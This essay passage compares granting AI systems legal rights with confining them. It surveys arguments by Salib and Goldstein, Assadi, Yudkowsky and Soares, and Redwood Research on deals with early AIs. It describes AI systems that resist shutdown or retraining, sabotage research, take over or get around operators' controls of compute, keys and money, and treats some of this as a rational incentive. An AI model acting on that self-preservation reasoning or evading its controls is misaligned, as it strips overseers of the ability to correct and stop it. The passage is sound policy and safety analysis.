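Some writers would give AI systems more to own and more ways to earn, which is nearly the opposite of confinement. Salib and Goldstein consider future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals differ somewhat from their developers'. Under present law, a developer owns such a system and has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it when a better one is available, so the system has reason to resist. Each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace.

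They argue that the law should let such systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. A contract can't make a promise of peace enforceable, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. But contracts can support many small exchanges, such as computing power for medical research, and the expected value of future trade gives both sides a reason not to fight. They doubt that a bare right not to be switched off would work, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems grew more powerful.

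In the running example, such rights would raise the agent's outside option, because an agent that can own property and sign contracts can work for anyone. They would also make the operator's promises enforceable and give the agent something to lose. If a court made the operator pay what it promised, the operator could offer 12 and the agreement would hold for w up to 7.5. If the court could also take 8 of the agent's property after a breach, the agreement would hold for w up to 9.5. An accurate court would prevent an operator from seizing a balance on a false accusation. The agent could leave its operator freely, but it would still depend on the legal system and could lose its property for a breach with any operator.

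Assadi argues that an AI that owned something would have reason to protect property rights even if AI systems didn't want to buy human labour, because stealing from people would make everyone's property less secure, including other AIs'. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth the other American states could take by force but don't, largely because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He also thinks paying AIs would encourage developers to make them trustworthy, since a developer could recover its training costs only if its AIs were willing to hand over part of their wages.

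In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reasoning for AIs much smarter than people. They argue that such AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as people respect each other's property but don't think a farmer steals eggs from his hens. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the right to make the big decisions, and predict that people would soon be running it regardless of the laws.

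The disagreement depends partly on whether AIs can verify each other's intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI they both trusted, and so wouldn't need to judge each other by how they treat people. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that a jointly built AI could contain hidden flaws. He accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly overtakes everyone else, but gives a rapid, software-driven explosion in AI capabilities only a 5 to 10 percent chance. Someone who thinks this more likely has less reason to trust property rights.

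An agent much more capable than people is a problem for confinement too, and perhaps a bigger one than for rights. Confinement depends on people controlling the machines, keys and money that the agent needs, and an agent that could ignore property law could probably get around those controls. Confinement and rights may both be useful only while AI systems still depend on people, and an operator can't rely on either indefinitely.

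Redwood Research's proposal for this earlier period concerns AIs that have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future but could help people deal with more dangerous successors. In return for payment, an AI might reveal that it is misaligned, report security weaknesses or stop sabotaging research. A more powerful AI might ignore any such offer and try to take over. Confinement reduces the payment needed for an early deal by making the AI's alternatives worse. Unlike confinement, the payment can advance the AI's goals outside the relationship, even after the AI has stopped running, provided that it kept its word.

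### If agents have interests

Assadi warns that AIs without rights might come to see themselves as a group opposed to people, and that slave revolts have often ended in massacres. This gives people reason to be careful, whether or not confinement wrongs the agent. The moral objection is that confinement may harm an agent even if it never rebels, provided the agent has welfare that matters morally. An agent with nowhere else to go has to accept lower pay and can't escape a bad operator.

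Nobody has settled whether any AI system has such interests. Salib and Goldstein set the question aside because their argument for rights rests on human safety and doesn't require an AI to be conscious. They add that people who worry about AI suffering should favour the same rights, because contracts and property would protect an AI's well-being more reliably than rules based on guesses about what is good for it.

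The objection is stronger against some forms of confinement than others. An operator that takes back its own keys and customer records when an agent leaves is treating the agent as it would a human employee. Keeping money that the agent has earned is harder to defend. Withholding computing power is hardest to defend, because an employee who loses a job goes on living, while an agent with nowhere to run stops altogether. That is also why computing power gives the operator its strongest hold over the agent.

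An operator that was unsure could reserve the harshest restrictions for agents that break the agreement, which would deter defection just as well as confining every agent that leaves. An honest agent would then leave only if it could do better elsewhere, and the operator could still try to keep it by offering more.
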